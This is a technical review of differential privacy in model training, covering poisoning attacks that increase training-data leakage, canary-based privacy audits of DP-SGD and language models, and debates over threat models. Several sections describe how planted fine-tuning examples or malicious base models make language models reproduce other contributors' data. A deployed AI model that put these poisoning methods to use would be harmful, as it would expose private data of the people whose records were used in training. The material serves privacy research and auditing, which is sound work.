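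| ε | Noise σ | Rank of the secret among the candidates | Model's loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | Between 51 and 100 | 4.81 |
| 100 | 0.25 | Between 51 and 100 | 4.01 |
| 500 | 0.16 | Between 6 and 50 | 3.76 |
| Infinite | 0.01 | Between 2 and 5 | 3.20 |
| Infinite | 0.001 | First | 1.90 |
| Infinite | 0.0001 | First | 0.71 |

The secret ranked first only when ε was infinite, meaning there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10 it ranked in the top 100, which it never did without poisoning. But it scored below the decoys' average, so the candidate list was probably not much longer than 100. The guarantee at ε = 10 is so weak that even a clear leak would not contradict it.

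Al Mamun and colleagues argue that differential privacy limits a record's influence on the parameters but not on the shape of the loss around the secret. But that shape follows from the parameters, so the guarantee also covers it by post-processing.

Their complaint that privacy makes models less useful is better supported. The model with ε = 10 had a loss of 4.81 on new text, compared with 0.71 for the model with hardly any noise, so it would be of little use. This was a small training run, though, and the result may not hold for much larger ones such as VaultGemma's.

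### Outsiders in real training data

Crowdsourcing, the reason Abadi and colleagues gave for assuming that an adversary controls other records, has become common with language models. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) lists several examples. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned the chatbot on conversations that users had shared on a website. The WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant datasets contain conversations contributed by users, and the LIMA dataset includes questions and answers from the public forum Stack Exchange.

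Outsiders can also add to the much larger collections of web text used for pre-training. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) note that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or post on Reddit. They cite research that found it practical to plant text in public sources such as Wikipedia's backup copies.

Furukawa and Oprea tested an attack by a contributor to a crowdsourced dataset. The adversary knows the dataset's general subject, but not the other contributions or which base model the developer will use. Once the model is finished, the adversary sees only the text it generates. The adversary contributes ordinary questions with answers, along with examples in which the user asks for a question on some topic and the assistant replies with one of the adversary's own questions. This seems to teach the model to answer such requests with questions from its training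 data, including those contributed by other people.

The researchers fine-tuned several models on 5,040 honest examples plus the planted ones, and asked each model for questions on many topics. They then counted the honest questions that the models reproduced almost word for word.

| Model and subject | No poisoning | 50 planted examples | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 2.38% | 8.84% | 8.44% | 11.3% |
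| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and coding | 1.90% | 5.85% | 6.07% | 6.86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and coding | 1.19% | 0.84% | 1.28% | 1.47% |

The attack does not always increase extraction. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and coding, 50 planted examples slightly reduced it. On a collection of general and financial questions, poisoning increased extraction from two models and reduced it from two others. Where the attack does work, adding unpoisoned data does not seem to weaken it. With 100 planted examples, extraction from Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% as the unpoisoned dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

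A more restricted adversary can only chat with a hosted model whose provider keeps the conversations for training. This adversary controls only the requests, since the hosted model generates the replies. With 100 planted examples, extraction from Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics still rose from 2.38% to 3.49%.

Filtering out the planted examples is difficult because they are sensible questions on the right subject. Furukawa and Oprea tried three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example. The best-scoring filter caught 39% of the planted examples, and 63% of the examples it flagged were not planted. Training only on the answers reduced the leakage of questions considerably, although poisoning still increased leakage slightly in three of four cases.

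Furukawa and Oprea did not test differentially private training. Such training might not stop the model from learning the planted behavior, since 50 records can have far more influence than one. But it would limit how much any single honest question could affect the model, and so how much the model could reveal about that question. The questions in these experiments came from public datasets. The attack would do more harm if used on medical or legal conversations, but nobody knows whether it would work as well on them.

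The experiments in this section give good reason to assume that an adversary controls some of the training data. Eight of about 25,000 images were enough for one attack, 50 of about 5,000 examples were enough for another, and a partner in joint training can supply half the data. None of the attacks needed the adversary to control every record except the target.

### Poisoned pre-trained models

An adversary may also influence the model before the developer adds any private data. Most developers start from a model that someone else trained and published, then fine-tune it on their own records. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists poisoning aimed at privacy among the threats that arise before fine-tuning.

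The principle is the same as with planted records. A dishonest provider could train the base model to have an unusually high loss on a particular document. If a fine-tuned version later has a low loss on that document, the developer probably trained on it. Mangaokar and colleagues cite a study in which poisoned base models made it easier to identify fine-tuning data. Furukawa and Oprea describe another in which poisoned pre-training text caused models to leak more of the personal information in their fine-tuning data.

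Furukawa and Oprea also compared their attack with one by a dishonest provider, who trains the base model to recite its future fine-tuning data in response to a certain kind of request. About 49% of the provider's instruction-tuning examples taught this behavior. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the poisoned base model increased near-verbatim extraction in four and reduced it in the other four. Furukawa and Oprea's attack, which planted 100 records in the fine-tuning data, increased it in all eight.

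Li and colleagues found similar variation when they tested other attacks on fine-tuned language models. Some attacks that edit a model's weights worked on older models but were much less effective on recent open ones. The tests concerned hidden triggers and safety behaviour, so they provide only indirect evidence about privacy.

Developers can reduce the risk by getting base models from a source they trust. DP-SGD also protects the fine-tuning data when the base model is malicious.

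### Misleading a membership test

Poisoning can also make a membership test give the wrong result. People increasingly want to use these tests as evidence, for instance when an author suspects that a company trained a model on their novels. Mangaokar and colleagues describe an author who plants text online that is not a copy of the novels but affects a model in much the same way. The test may then wrongly indicate that a company used the novels. Someone could also alter text that is in the training data so that the test misses it.

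Such cases depend on what counts as a member. Because paraphrases and partial copies are common online, researchers have proposed treating a text as a member if the training data contains anything similar enough, such as a passage that shares a run of seven tokens with it. The attack exploits the difference between this definition and what the test detects. To produce a false alarm, the adversary starts with a text that counts as similar and changes it until it no longer does, while keeping its effect on the model nearly the same. To hide a member, the adversary starts with an unrelated text and changes it just enough to count as similar.

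The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter language model, on data they had poisoned in both ways. The best test compares the model's loss with that of a second model. Under the seven-token definition, its AUC fell from 0.647 to 0.089, far below random guessing. When only exact copies counted as members, it fell from 0.625 to 0.022. Combining evidence from many texts did not help. Under the seven-token definition, a test designed to judge whole datasets strongly indicated the opposite of the true membership.

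An AUC near zero means that the test's answers would almost always be right if they were reversed. The adversary would learn nothing from reversing them, because in these experiments it already knew which texts were members. The attack works against a third party, such as a judge or regulator, who does not know that the data has been poisoned.

Mangaokar and colleagues also prove that if the planted texts imitate the originals perfectly, a test that beats guessing on clean data will do worse than guessing on poisoned data, by at least as large a margin. The imitation is imperfect in practice, but the tests that did best on clean data were still often among the worst after poisoning.

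This makes membership tests weaker proof in a dispute over a model trained on web text, where neither side can rule out planted passages. A developer auditing their own training procedure is in a better position because they choose the records for each training run and can check whether each guess is correct.

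## Measuring what each capability adds

A developer can run a privacy audit by playing the membership game against their own training procedure, giving the adversary one more capability at a time and measuring how much the leakage rises. The proved ε is an upper limit on the leakage and the audit gives a lower limit, so the true ε lies between them.

### From wrong guesses to a lower bound

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used crafted training records to audit DP-SGD. Most later audits follow the same steps:

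1. Choose two neighbouring datasets that differ only in a canary, a record made to be easy to detect.
2. Train many models on each dataset, with fresh random numbers every time.
3. Give each model a score, such as its loss on the canary, and guess "canary present" if the score passes a threshold.
4. Count the false positives and the false negatives (models that did train on the canary but that the adversary missed).
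5. Replace both observed error rates with upper confidence limits, the highest true rates that are still plausible given the counts.
6. Convert these limits into a value of ε.

Call the two upper limits FP⁺ and FN⁺. With the chosen level of confidence, usually 95%, the true ε is at least the larger of

ln((1 − δ − FN⁺) / FP⁺) and ln((1 − δ − FP⁺) / FN⁺)

The first expression is the earlier limit on the true-positive rate, solved for ε. The second comes from exchanging the datasets.

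The number of trials limits what an audit can certify. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and the adversary never makes a mistake. The true error rates may still be above zero. If one of them were 0.37%, the chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 trials would be 0.9963¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.5%. Allowing a 2.5% risk for each rate gives 95% confidence overall, and the lower bound is

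ln(0.9963 / 0.0037) ≈ 5.6

A procedure that published every training record would get the same result. To certify an ε of 8, the auditor would need about 11,000 models of each kind and an adversary who made no mistakes.

In an audit, the crafted record, or canary, is itself the target, and it is the only difference between the two datasets being compared. When Tramèr and colleagues planted mislabelled images to expose other people's photographs, the planted images were in both datasets. A high audit result therefore shows that the training procedure can leak an unusual record, but not that an outsider could expose an ordinary one.

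### A canary that survives clipping

Most poisoned records work by producing very large gradients, which clipping shrinks. Jagielski and colleagues instead chose an input that points in the direction where the real data varies least, so that even a small effect on the model is detectable. They inserted up to eight copies and, because of group privacy, divided the measured leakage by the number of copies. For a network trained on shopping records with a proved ε of 4, their attack gave a lower bound on ε of 0.46, while ordinary membership inference gave 0.04.

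Fixing the starting parameters made a large difference to the measured ε. The researchers also trained a small network to tell T-shirts from trousers, with a clipping limit of 1 and a proved ε of 4. They measured 0.75 when every run started from the same parameters and 0.20 with the usual random start. They then removed the noise, which leaves no privacy guarantee. With fixed starting parameters, the audit gave 4.54, the most that 500 trials can certify at 99% confidence. With random ones, it gave only 0.42, which on its own might have suggested that the training was quite private.

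### Six adversaries

In 2021 Nasr and colleagues used audits to compare capabilities. They defined six adversaries, each at least as powerful as the one before.

| Adversary | Sees | Chooses |
|---|---|---|
| API user | The final model's loss on the target | Nothing (the target is a random record) |
| Static poisoning | The final model's loss on the target | The target record, before training |
| Intermediate poisoning | Every iterate | The target record, before training |
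| Adaptive poisoning | Every iterate | A new record at each step |
| Gradient attack | Every iterate | The inserted gradient |
| Dataset attack | Every iterate | The inserted gradient, all the other records and the learning rate |

The API user relies on the simple loss attack. On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 4, this adversary had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which gave a lower bound on ε of 0.31. Part of the gap between 0.31 and 4 is due to the small number of trials. If the measured rates were exact, the bound would be ln(0.017/0.002) ≈ 2.1. But two false positives in 1,000 trials are compatible with an underlying rate of 0.7%, and 17 true positives with an underlying rate of 1%, which reduces the ratio to about 1.4. On handwritten digits the adversary did no better than chance, perhaps because the images are so alike that adding one hardly changes the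 model.

In the static attack, the adversary trains its own models and alters an image until those models have a high loss on it. A model that did not train on the altered image is then unlikely to have a low loss on it. The measured leakage rose on all three datasets, to within roughly a factor of ten of the proved values.

Access to every iterate added only a little more. This adversary computed the loss on the target at each iterate and took either the average or the maximum. It did not subtract successive iterates to isolate the noisy gradients, so the small gain is weak evidence about how much an adversary could learn from the iterates.

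The adaptive adversary inserts a different record at each training step, designed to change the model's loss on a separate test image. On the shopping records, with a proved ε of 2, this raised the lower bound on ε from 0.25 to 0.37. A participant in federated learning can insert records during training in this way, unlike someone who only contributes to a dataset before training starts.

The fifth adversary inserts a gradient instead of a record. It finds parameters that ordinary training barely changes, pushes half of them up and half down, and looks for this pattern in the differences between iterates. This consistently worked better than inserting records. At a proved ε of 1, the lower bound was 0.3, and the gap widened as the proved ε grew. This adversary also makes better use of the iterates than the previous two, so the experiment changed two things at once.

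In the dataset attack, the adversary labels all the other records with the untrained model's own answers. The model already fits these records perfectly, so their gradients are zero and cannot obscure the inserted gradient. The noise added in training would change the parameters and soon spoil this fit, so Nasr and colleagues set the learning rate to zero. This is a fair test of the proof because the guarantee covers any learning rate. However, the parameters never change, so the model learns nothing and the adversary has to see the noisy gradients directly, as the standard proof allows. With a proved ε of 4, the lower bound was 3.6.

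### How much the crafted dataset adds

When reporting the result for the crafted dataset, Nasr and colleagues write that removing the influence of the other records tightens the bound "significantly". In their conclusion, however, they call the attack using this dataset "only marginally more effective" than one on real datasets such as CIFAR-10.

Their figures fit the first description better. The gradient attack reached 0.3 out of 1 and fell further behind at larger values, while the dataset attack reached 3.6 out of 4. But the comparison is unfair, because Nasr and colleagues ran the dataset attack a million times and the other attacks 1,000 times each. With so few trials, even a very good attack can produce a low bound, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from controlling the other records.

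Two years later, an overlapping group of researchers settled most of this question in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). They report that on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the 2021 approach had certified a lower bound of less than 1 on the privacy loss ε, where the proved upper bound was 8, even when the adversary could insert gradients. They came close to the proved bound on the same dataset by improving both the attack and the statistics.

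Their adversary inserts a canary gradient that affects only one parameter, as in the later audits by Cebere and colleagues. Unlike in those audits, the adversary reads the noisy gradient at that parameter after every step. After rescaling, the readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 without the canary and on 1 with it. The other records barely affect that parameter, so the adversary does not have to choose them or subtract their contribution.

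The statistical improvement uses the known shape of the noise. Gaussian noise with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ ≈ 0.25, where μ is the distance between two bell curves that the adversary has to tell apart. At a false-positive rate of 23%, the best possible attack finds about 31% of members. The older formula converts these rates into ln(0.31/0.23) ≈ 0.3, so a perfect attack appears to show that the proof is loose. That formula gives the full ε only at extremely low error rates, which an auditor needs a huge number of trials to measure. The newer method estimates μ first:

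μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FP⁺) − Φ⁻¹(FN⁺)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. In the example, ignoring the confidence limits, this gives 0.74 − 0.49 = 0.25, which converts back to ε = 1. In one test, the newer method needed 1,000 observations for a tight result, while the older one needed 100 million. Each training step supplies an observation, so two training runs are enough.

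The table shows the results for an image classifier trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column uses a Bayesian estimate instead of confidence limits.

| Proved ε | Older formula | Newer method | Newer method, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

The researchers obtained similar values on shopping records and on images made of random pixels. An adversary who sees every update and can insert a gradient therefore gains little from controlling the other training records. Shuffled batches are an exception. Annamalai and colleagues found violations with them only when the adversary also chose some of the other gradients.

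When the adversary saw every step but could insert only an image, not a gradient, the estimates still stayed close to the proved values up to about ε = 10 for one type of network. For a simpler network on the same photographs, the estimates were much lower.

These estimates also assume that the training run meets the conditions of composition theory, because the audit measures the leakage of individual steps and uses that theory to calculate the total for the whole run. If a program selects its batches incorrectly, for example, this kind of audit will probably miss the error.

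### Thresholds chosen after the fact

An auditor also has to choose the threshold that separates "present" from "absent". Jagielski and colleagues trained a separate set of models to choose it. Many later auditors instead tried every threshold on the same scores and reported the highest lower bound. Some thresholds look good by luck, so the reported bound tends to be too high. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that such bounds are technically invalid, but followed the common practice.

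*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* measures the effect in simulations where the true leakage was known. Lower bounds with a nominal confidence of 95% exceeded the true value in up to 19.4% of audits, when they should have done so in at most 5%. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the threshold on separate data or by using wider confidence limits that hold for all thresholds at once.

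The same paper repeats several well-known audits with valid methods. One of them takes less compute because it needs only a single training run. The auditor prepares thousands of canaries, tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one, and has the adversary guess which were included. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right. An adversary who makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right shows, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least 1.6.

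| Audit | Proved ε | Usual method | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update visible, inserted gradients | 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| Every update visible, inserted gradients | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| One training run with many canaries | 8 | 5.18 | 4.39 |
| Final model only, worst-case starting parameters | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| Final model only, worst-case starting parameters | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

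The valid methods are conservative, so bias explains only part of each reduction. The tight results of 2023 are still good estimates of the leakage, but an auditor can certify noticeably less leakage than they suggest.

### Audits of finished models

Most attackers see only the finished model, and audits under this restriction usually detect much less leakage. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers with a blank or mislabelled canary image and 1,000 without, all with a proved ε of 8. The highest estimate of ε from the final models was about 1.6. The estimate was lower for the other network and for shopping records, and the audit detected no leakage on images of random pixels.

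The protection came from the noise. When the researchers clipped the gradients to a length of 1 but added no noise, the same kind of audit gave 26.8. (It can exceed 5.6 because the newer method extrapolates from the assumed shape of the curve.)

Audits detect more leakage when they use better canaries. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), the auditor adjusts the canary images by calculating how changes to them would affect the trained model. In audits with a single training run and access only to the final model, one way of calculating the bound gave values several times higher with these canaries than with random or mislabelled images. The gains were less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of the signal. Some of the earlier low results must therefore have been due to weak canaries.

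The last two rows of the previous table show the largest leakage from final models. They come from Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audit, which used worst-case starting parameters. Even after the correction, the audit certifies leakage of 8.06, against a proved limit of 10. An adversary does not choose the starting parameters when a developer sets them randomly or takes them from a public model they trust.

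### Audits of language models

Language models are expensive to train, so auditors usually put many canaries into a single fine-tuning run. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) describes such audits of a small version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Enron emails with a proved ε of 4 or 8. The measured ε was mostly above 1 when fine-tuning changed all the parameters, but it was not always above 1 with LoRA.

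A canary for LoRA must be unusual enough to stand out but not so strange that the few trainable parameters cannot learn it. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write canaries with its randomness turned up, which gives odd but mostly grammatical text. They put 3,000 of these into the training data of Gemma 3 12B and kept another 3,000 out for comparison. They scored each canary by how much more probable it was under the fine-tuned model than under the original. These canaries produced stronger membership and reconstruction signals than earlier designs. When LoRA trained more parameters, the most easily memorized canaries were more random.

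Mitchell and colleagues also audited synthetic text, which developers sometimes release in place of a model. They fine-tuned a second model on the synthetic text and tested it for the original canaries. This test detected the canaries' influence even when it was spread thinly over the whole text, which a search for copied passages would miss. Their main results are for models trained without differential privacy, so they show how sensitive the audit is rather than how well DP-SGD works.

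*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares private and ordinary fine-tuning of two models with about a billion parameters each.

| Model and training | Membership AUC | Extraction of canaries inserted once | Highest extraction of repeated canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, no privacy | 0.66 | 0.3% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ε = 3, 5 or 8 | 0.49 | 0% | 0% |
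| Gemma 3 1B, no privacy | 0.97 | 30% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 1B, ε = 3, 5 or 8 | 0.49 | 0% | 0% |

DP-SGD reduced these attacks to roughly chance performance (AUC near 0.5), even on repeated canaries, for which the guarantee is weaker. The results were practically the same at ε = 3 and ε = 8, although the guarantee at ε = 3 is far stronger. Because the attacks detected no leakage at either level, they can't show how the true leakage differs. AUC also measures average performance, so a few records could still be exposed even when it is near 0.5.

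### Two readings of a gap

Nasr and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that when an audit finds a much smaller ε than the proved one, either the proof is too pessimistic and the training is more private than it guarantees, or the attack is too weak and a better one would find a larger ε. Even with the best possible attack, a gap can remain if the audit runs too few trials or converts error rates into ε inefficiently.

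For an adversary who sees every update and can insert gradients, the gap between measured leakage and the proved bound was mostly due to weak attacks. Between 2021 and 2023, the measured ε on ordinary photographs rose from below 1 to about 7, against a proved bound of 8, although DP-SGD had not changed. A better proof for this adversary could therefore lower the bound only slightly.

It is still unknown whether ordinary starting parameters and ordinary records give real extra protection against an adversary who sees only the finished model. Such protection would explain the low measurements. But the optimised canaries raised those measurements several times over, and nobody knows how much the next improvement will raise them.

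Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that scores individual records during training and leaves out the most unusual ones. The proved ε stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed, but a wide range of audits that insert records, called canaries, now gave an ε of about zero. Canaries are usually conspicuous, so the filter tends to remove them before they influence the model. Modi and colleagues conclude that either the filtered training is more private than the proof shows or auditors need new tests. They also designed canaries to get past the filter, and the measured leakage was still lower than without the filter. This makes it more plausible that the filtered training is more private than proved, but a canary that looks ordinary and still leaves a strong trace would count against that explanation.

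An audit tests particular datasets, canaries and attacks, while a differential privacy guarantee covers all possible ones, so more computing power will not let an audit prove the guarantee. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that finding a procedure's exact ε by running it is infeasible. They compare auditing to codebreaking, where failed attacks give some confidence in a cipher but cannot prove it secure.

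An audit can be much more conclusive when it finds too much leakage. If a valid lower bound is above the claimed ε, either the proof or the program is wrong, at the stated level of confidence. Nasr and colleagues tested this in 2023 by deliberately adding errors to programs with a claimed ε of 1.27 for a single step. When a program clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, the audit found an ε above 35. It also detected the errors in a program that drew its noise from only 100 possible seeds and in one that added slightly too little noise, giving a true ε of 1.57. The older methods did not detect the missing noise even when the true ε was 2.17.

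## Whether to guard against the strongest adversary

Audits show that attackers who see only a finished model usually learn much less than the proved ε allows. A developer still has to set the noise before training, and so has to decide which attacker to plan for. The argument for planning for the strongest one has four premises:

- A bound that holds against the strongest adversary also holds against every weaker one.
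- A released model stays exposed while attacks improve and outsiders learn more.
- Nobody can reliably list what future attackers will lack.
- The loss of accuracy and the extra computing are acceptable.

### Weaker attackers and future ones

A bound proved against the strongest adversary also holds against weaker ones, although it limits only the effect of one record. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, point out two practical advantages of a worst-case bound: it applies to any dataset and lets developers compare procedures.

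The claim about lasting exposure applies fully to open weights, which nobody can recall, and less to a model behind an API.

The claim about future attackers is more convincing for what they know than for what they see, because a later leak can add to their knowledge. A developer who deletes the noise and the checkpoints after training can be fairly sure that nobody will read them later, but researchers can't yet use this to prove a lower ε for ordinary deep networks.

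### The price in accuracy and computing

*VaultGemma* gives the clearest recent figures for a language model trained privately from the start. The table shows percentage scores on four standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the right ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
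| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Privacy does not account for the whole gap. Google trained VaultGemma with the older Gemma 2 recipe, while Gemma 3 had a newer one.

Some of the loss would probably remain even if the developer planned for a weaker attacker. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model essentially does not retain a fact that occurs in only one training sequence. Trivia questions often depend on rare facts, and a model that could answer them would reveal those facts to anyone able to type a question, even if its weights were hidden.

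The cost in computing comes from the size of the batches. VaultGemma's noise has σ = 0.614, and it affects every one of about a billion parameters. The noise vector therefore has a typical length of

0.614 × √1,000,000,000 × C ≈ 19,400 C

where C is the clipping limit. Dividing by a batch of 518,000 sequences reduces this to 0.04 C. With a batch of 5,000 it would be 3.9 C, almost four times the greatest possible length of the average gradient. Over 100,000 steps, such large batches add up to about 53 trillion tokens, four times the 13 trillion in the dataset. Google used 2,048 specialised chips for a model small enough to run on a phone.

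*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how computing power, privacy and accuracy trade off in this kind of training. Google used these laws to plan VaultGemma, and the model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction. Under these laws, the best setup uses a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training. Raising ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds computing power or data, so at this scale, loosening the privacy target would not by itself recover most of the lost accuracy.

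Whether the loss in performance is acceptable depends on the use. A hospital that needs a classifier for one task may lose a few points of accuracy, but a company that wants a general-purpose assistant would have to accept a model several years behind its competitors'.

### The case for a weaker adversary

Critics object that developers add noise to protect against an attacker who may not exist. The resulting loss of accuracy harms real people, such as patients who get a worse diagnosis. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) add in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that unnecessary noise can also make models less fair and their predictions less consistent.

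Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, state the objection mathematically. They consider one pass over shuffled data in M steps, with an adversary who sees every noisy update. They prove that either the noise level σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M), or the adversary can do substantially better than guessing. For 10,000 steps, the threshold is 0.23. With less noise, an adversary facing worst-case data can get both the false-positive and false-negative rates down to 27%. The threshold falls slowly as the number of steps grows, and is still 0.16 at a billion steps. A similar limit applies to independently sampled batches. In their experiments, noise at the threshold reduced accuracy considerably. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed adversary rather than to DP-SGD itself.

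The theorem sets a fairly low minimum for the noise, and VaultGemma used more than twice that amount. The accuracy lost at a given σ also depends on the batch size, so a developer with enough data can reduce the loss by using larger batches, which require more computing power.

Many developers deal with this drawback by keeping the worst-case proof and accepting a large ε. According to *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees*, this is the only relaxation of differential privacy in widespread use. The informal defence is that real adversaries, natural data and well-behaved algorithms make actual privacy stronger than ε implies. There is some evidence for this in experiments cited by Swanberg and colleagues, where the best reconstruction attacks failed against DP-SGD even with ε between 100 and a billion.

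But those experiments tested only the attacks that existed at the time, and a large ε can fail to protect against an ordinary attacker. Suppose a city publishes how many residents have each of many diseases, using the standard method for adding noise to counts with ε = 10. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* points out that at least 99% of these counts would still round to the exact number, so anyone who can read the table can recover nearly all the true counts by rounding. Deep networks do not reveal counts this directly, but ε = 10 is the same guarantee in both cases.

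Dropping the least plausible assumption, that the adversary controls all the other records, would reduce the noise needed by less than critics think. DP-SGD has to add enough noise to hide one clipped gradient, no matter who wrote the other records. To justify less noise, a developer has to assume something else, for example that the attacker does not know the other records, cannot see the iterates, or wants to learn only one particular fact.

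A developer who reports ε = 10 and calls the model private is assuming a weaker attacker without saying which one. Several researchers propose making that assumption explicit. The developer would still use clipping and noise, but would calculate the risk from a stated attacker or for a stated attack goal.

### An attacker who has never seen the target

Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model*, consider a weaker attacker, who may know and even choose every other record but has never seen the target record. This attacker can work out what training would produce without the target and check whether the real result looks different. An attacker who has the target record also knows what kind of difference to look for.

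For the image classifier with ε = 8 and μ = 1.57, an attacker who knows the target has to tell a number centred on 0 from one centred on 1.57. An attacker who does not know the target cannot tell whether the number would go up or down, so they have to check for a shift in either direction. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this lowers the highest possible true-positive rate from 22% to 16%.

The difference grows with the number of directions in which the target could move the parameters. When there are many, the attacker can only check whether the total change is unusually large, and noise in the other directions hides the target's effect. With a million equally possible directions, the true-positive rate would be barely above 1%. Kaissis and colleagues mostly use the figure for a single direction, because an attacker who designs the other records may be able to confine the target's effect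 to one parameter.

They used the lower risk to justify adding less noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 67% to 81% at a nominal ε of 1. It rose only from 78% to 80% on a task of classifying how two sentences relate, and from 46% to 48% on the large photograph collection ImageNet at a nominal ε of 10.

The models trained with less noise have a real ε above the nominal one, and if an attacker obtains the target record, only the weaker guarantee given by the real ε holds. This is a serious drawback, because people who want to know whether someone's file is in the training data often have the file or something close to it. The relaxed guarantee suits a model trained on hospital records that never leave the building better than one trained on text from the web.

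### An attacker with a stated goal

*Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who knows all the other records and sees the model's parameters after every training step, but wants to learn only one attribute of the target. Cherubin and colleagues argue that a person's race or age may be secret even though their participation in a census is not.

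For membership, they derive a simple limit on the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates:

gap ≤ erf(q√T / (√2 σ)), approximately

Here q is the sampling rate, T is the number of steps and erf is a standard function that measures areas under a bell curve. For attribute inference, the calculation uses a measured shift instead of the largest shift that clipping allows. At each step, the program fills in every possible value of the attribute and records how far the gradient moves.

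They applied both limits to the same network, trained on shopping records, so ε was the same for both. An attacker could correctly guess membership at most 57% of the time, and whether a customer had bought a particular product at most 51% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the limit on the true-positive rate was 23% for membership and 11% for the purchase.

This attribute was easy to protect because one of 600 products hardly changes a customer's gradient. On census data, where the attribute was age, the success rates were closer, at 56% for membership and 53% for age. Cherubin and colleagues also show that no better limit holds for all attributes, because changing an attribute could completely reverse a gradient. Their limit is based on measurements of the private data, so publishing it may reveal who is in the dataset. The approximation is also poor when σ is below 1, as it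 is for VaultGemma.

*Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* proposes a guarantee with one ε for the whole person and a smaller one for each attribute. A procedure might have ε = 10 per person but ε = 1 per attribute, and the per-attribute guarantee would hold even against an adversary who knows the person's other attributes. The paper gives such procedures for statistics and simple classifiers. Cherubin and colleagues consider mechanisms of this kind impractical for machine learning.

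### An attacker with a stated chance of guessing right

Kulynych and colleagues use one formula to bound an attacker's success at re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction. They assume the attacker knows every record except the target and has some idea of what the target might be. The baseline is the attacker's chance of success without the model. The formula treats this baseline as a false-positive rate, and the bound is the highest true-positive rate that the full privacy curve allows at that rate.

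For the state-level figures from the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a standard calculation puts the upper limit on an attacker's gain over the baseline at more than 99 percentage points. An older method based on Rényi divergence puts it at 73 points, and the new formula at 52. The attacker is equally strong in all three cases, so the improvement comes only from better mathematics. When GPT-2 was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with the attacker's gain limited to 15 points, the same improvement allowed less noise and raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. Loose calculations therefore caused part of the accuracy loss that had seemed necessary to guard against a strong adversary.

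The paper also gives a gain of less than 0.001 percentage points for an attacker trying to infer whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000. This is less reassuring than it looks, because someone who calls everybody healthy is already right 99.99% of the time, so no attack could add more than 0.01 points. Suppose instead that the attacker has to pick the true value from 10,000 equally likely ones, and that the curve has the shape that Gaussian noise produces. A maximum gain of 52 points then corresponds to μ ≈ 1.41, and the formula allows the chance of success to rise from 0.01% to about 1%, which is still small but about a hundred times the baseline.

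Swanberg and colleagues extend such limits to attacks on many people at once and to guesses that are only approximately right. With δ = 0, the chance of success against each person is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/baseline)

For one person, this is equivalent to the earlier limit on posterior odds. Suppose 100 people each have a secret with ten equally likely values. An attacker guessing at random gets about 10 right. With a release at ε = 1, the attacker can get at most about 23 right on average, and at ε = 10, almost all of them. The calculation assumes that the secrets are independent, but the attacker may know and choose any other records in the dataset.

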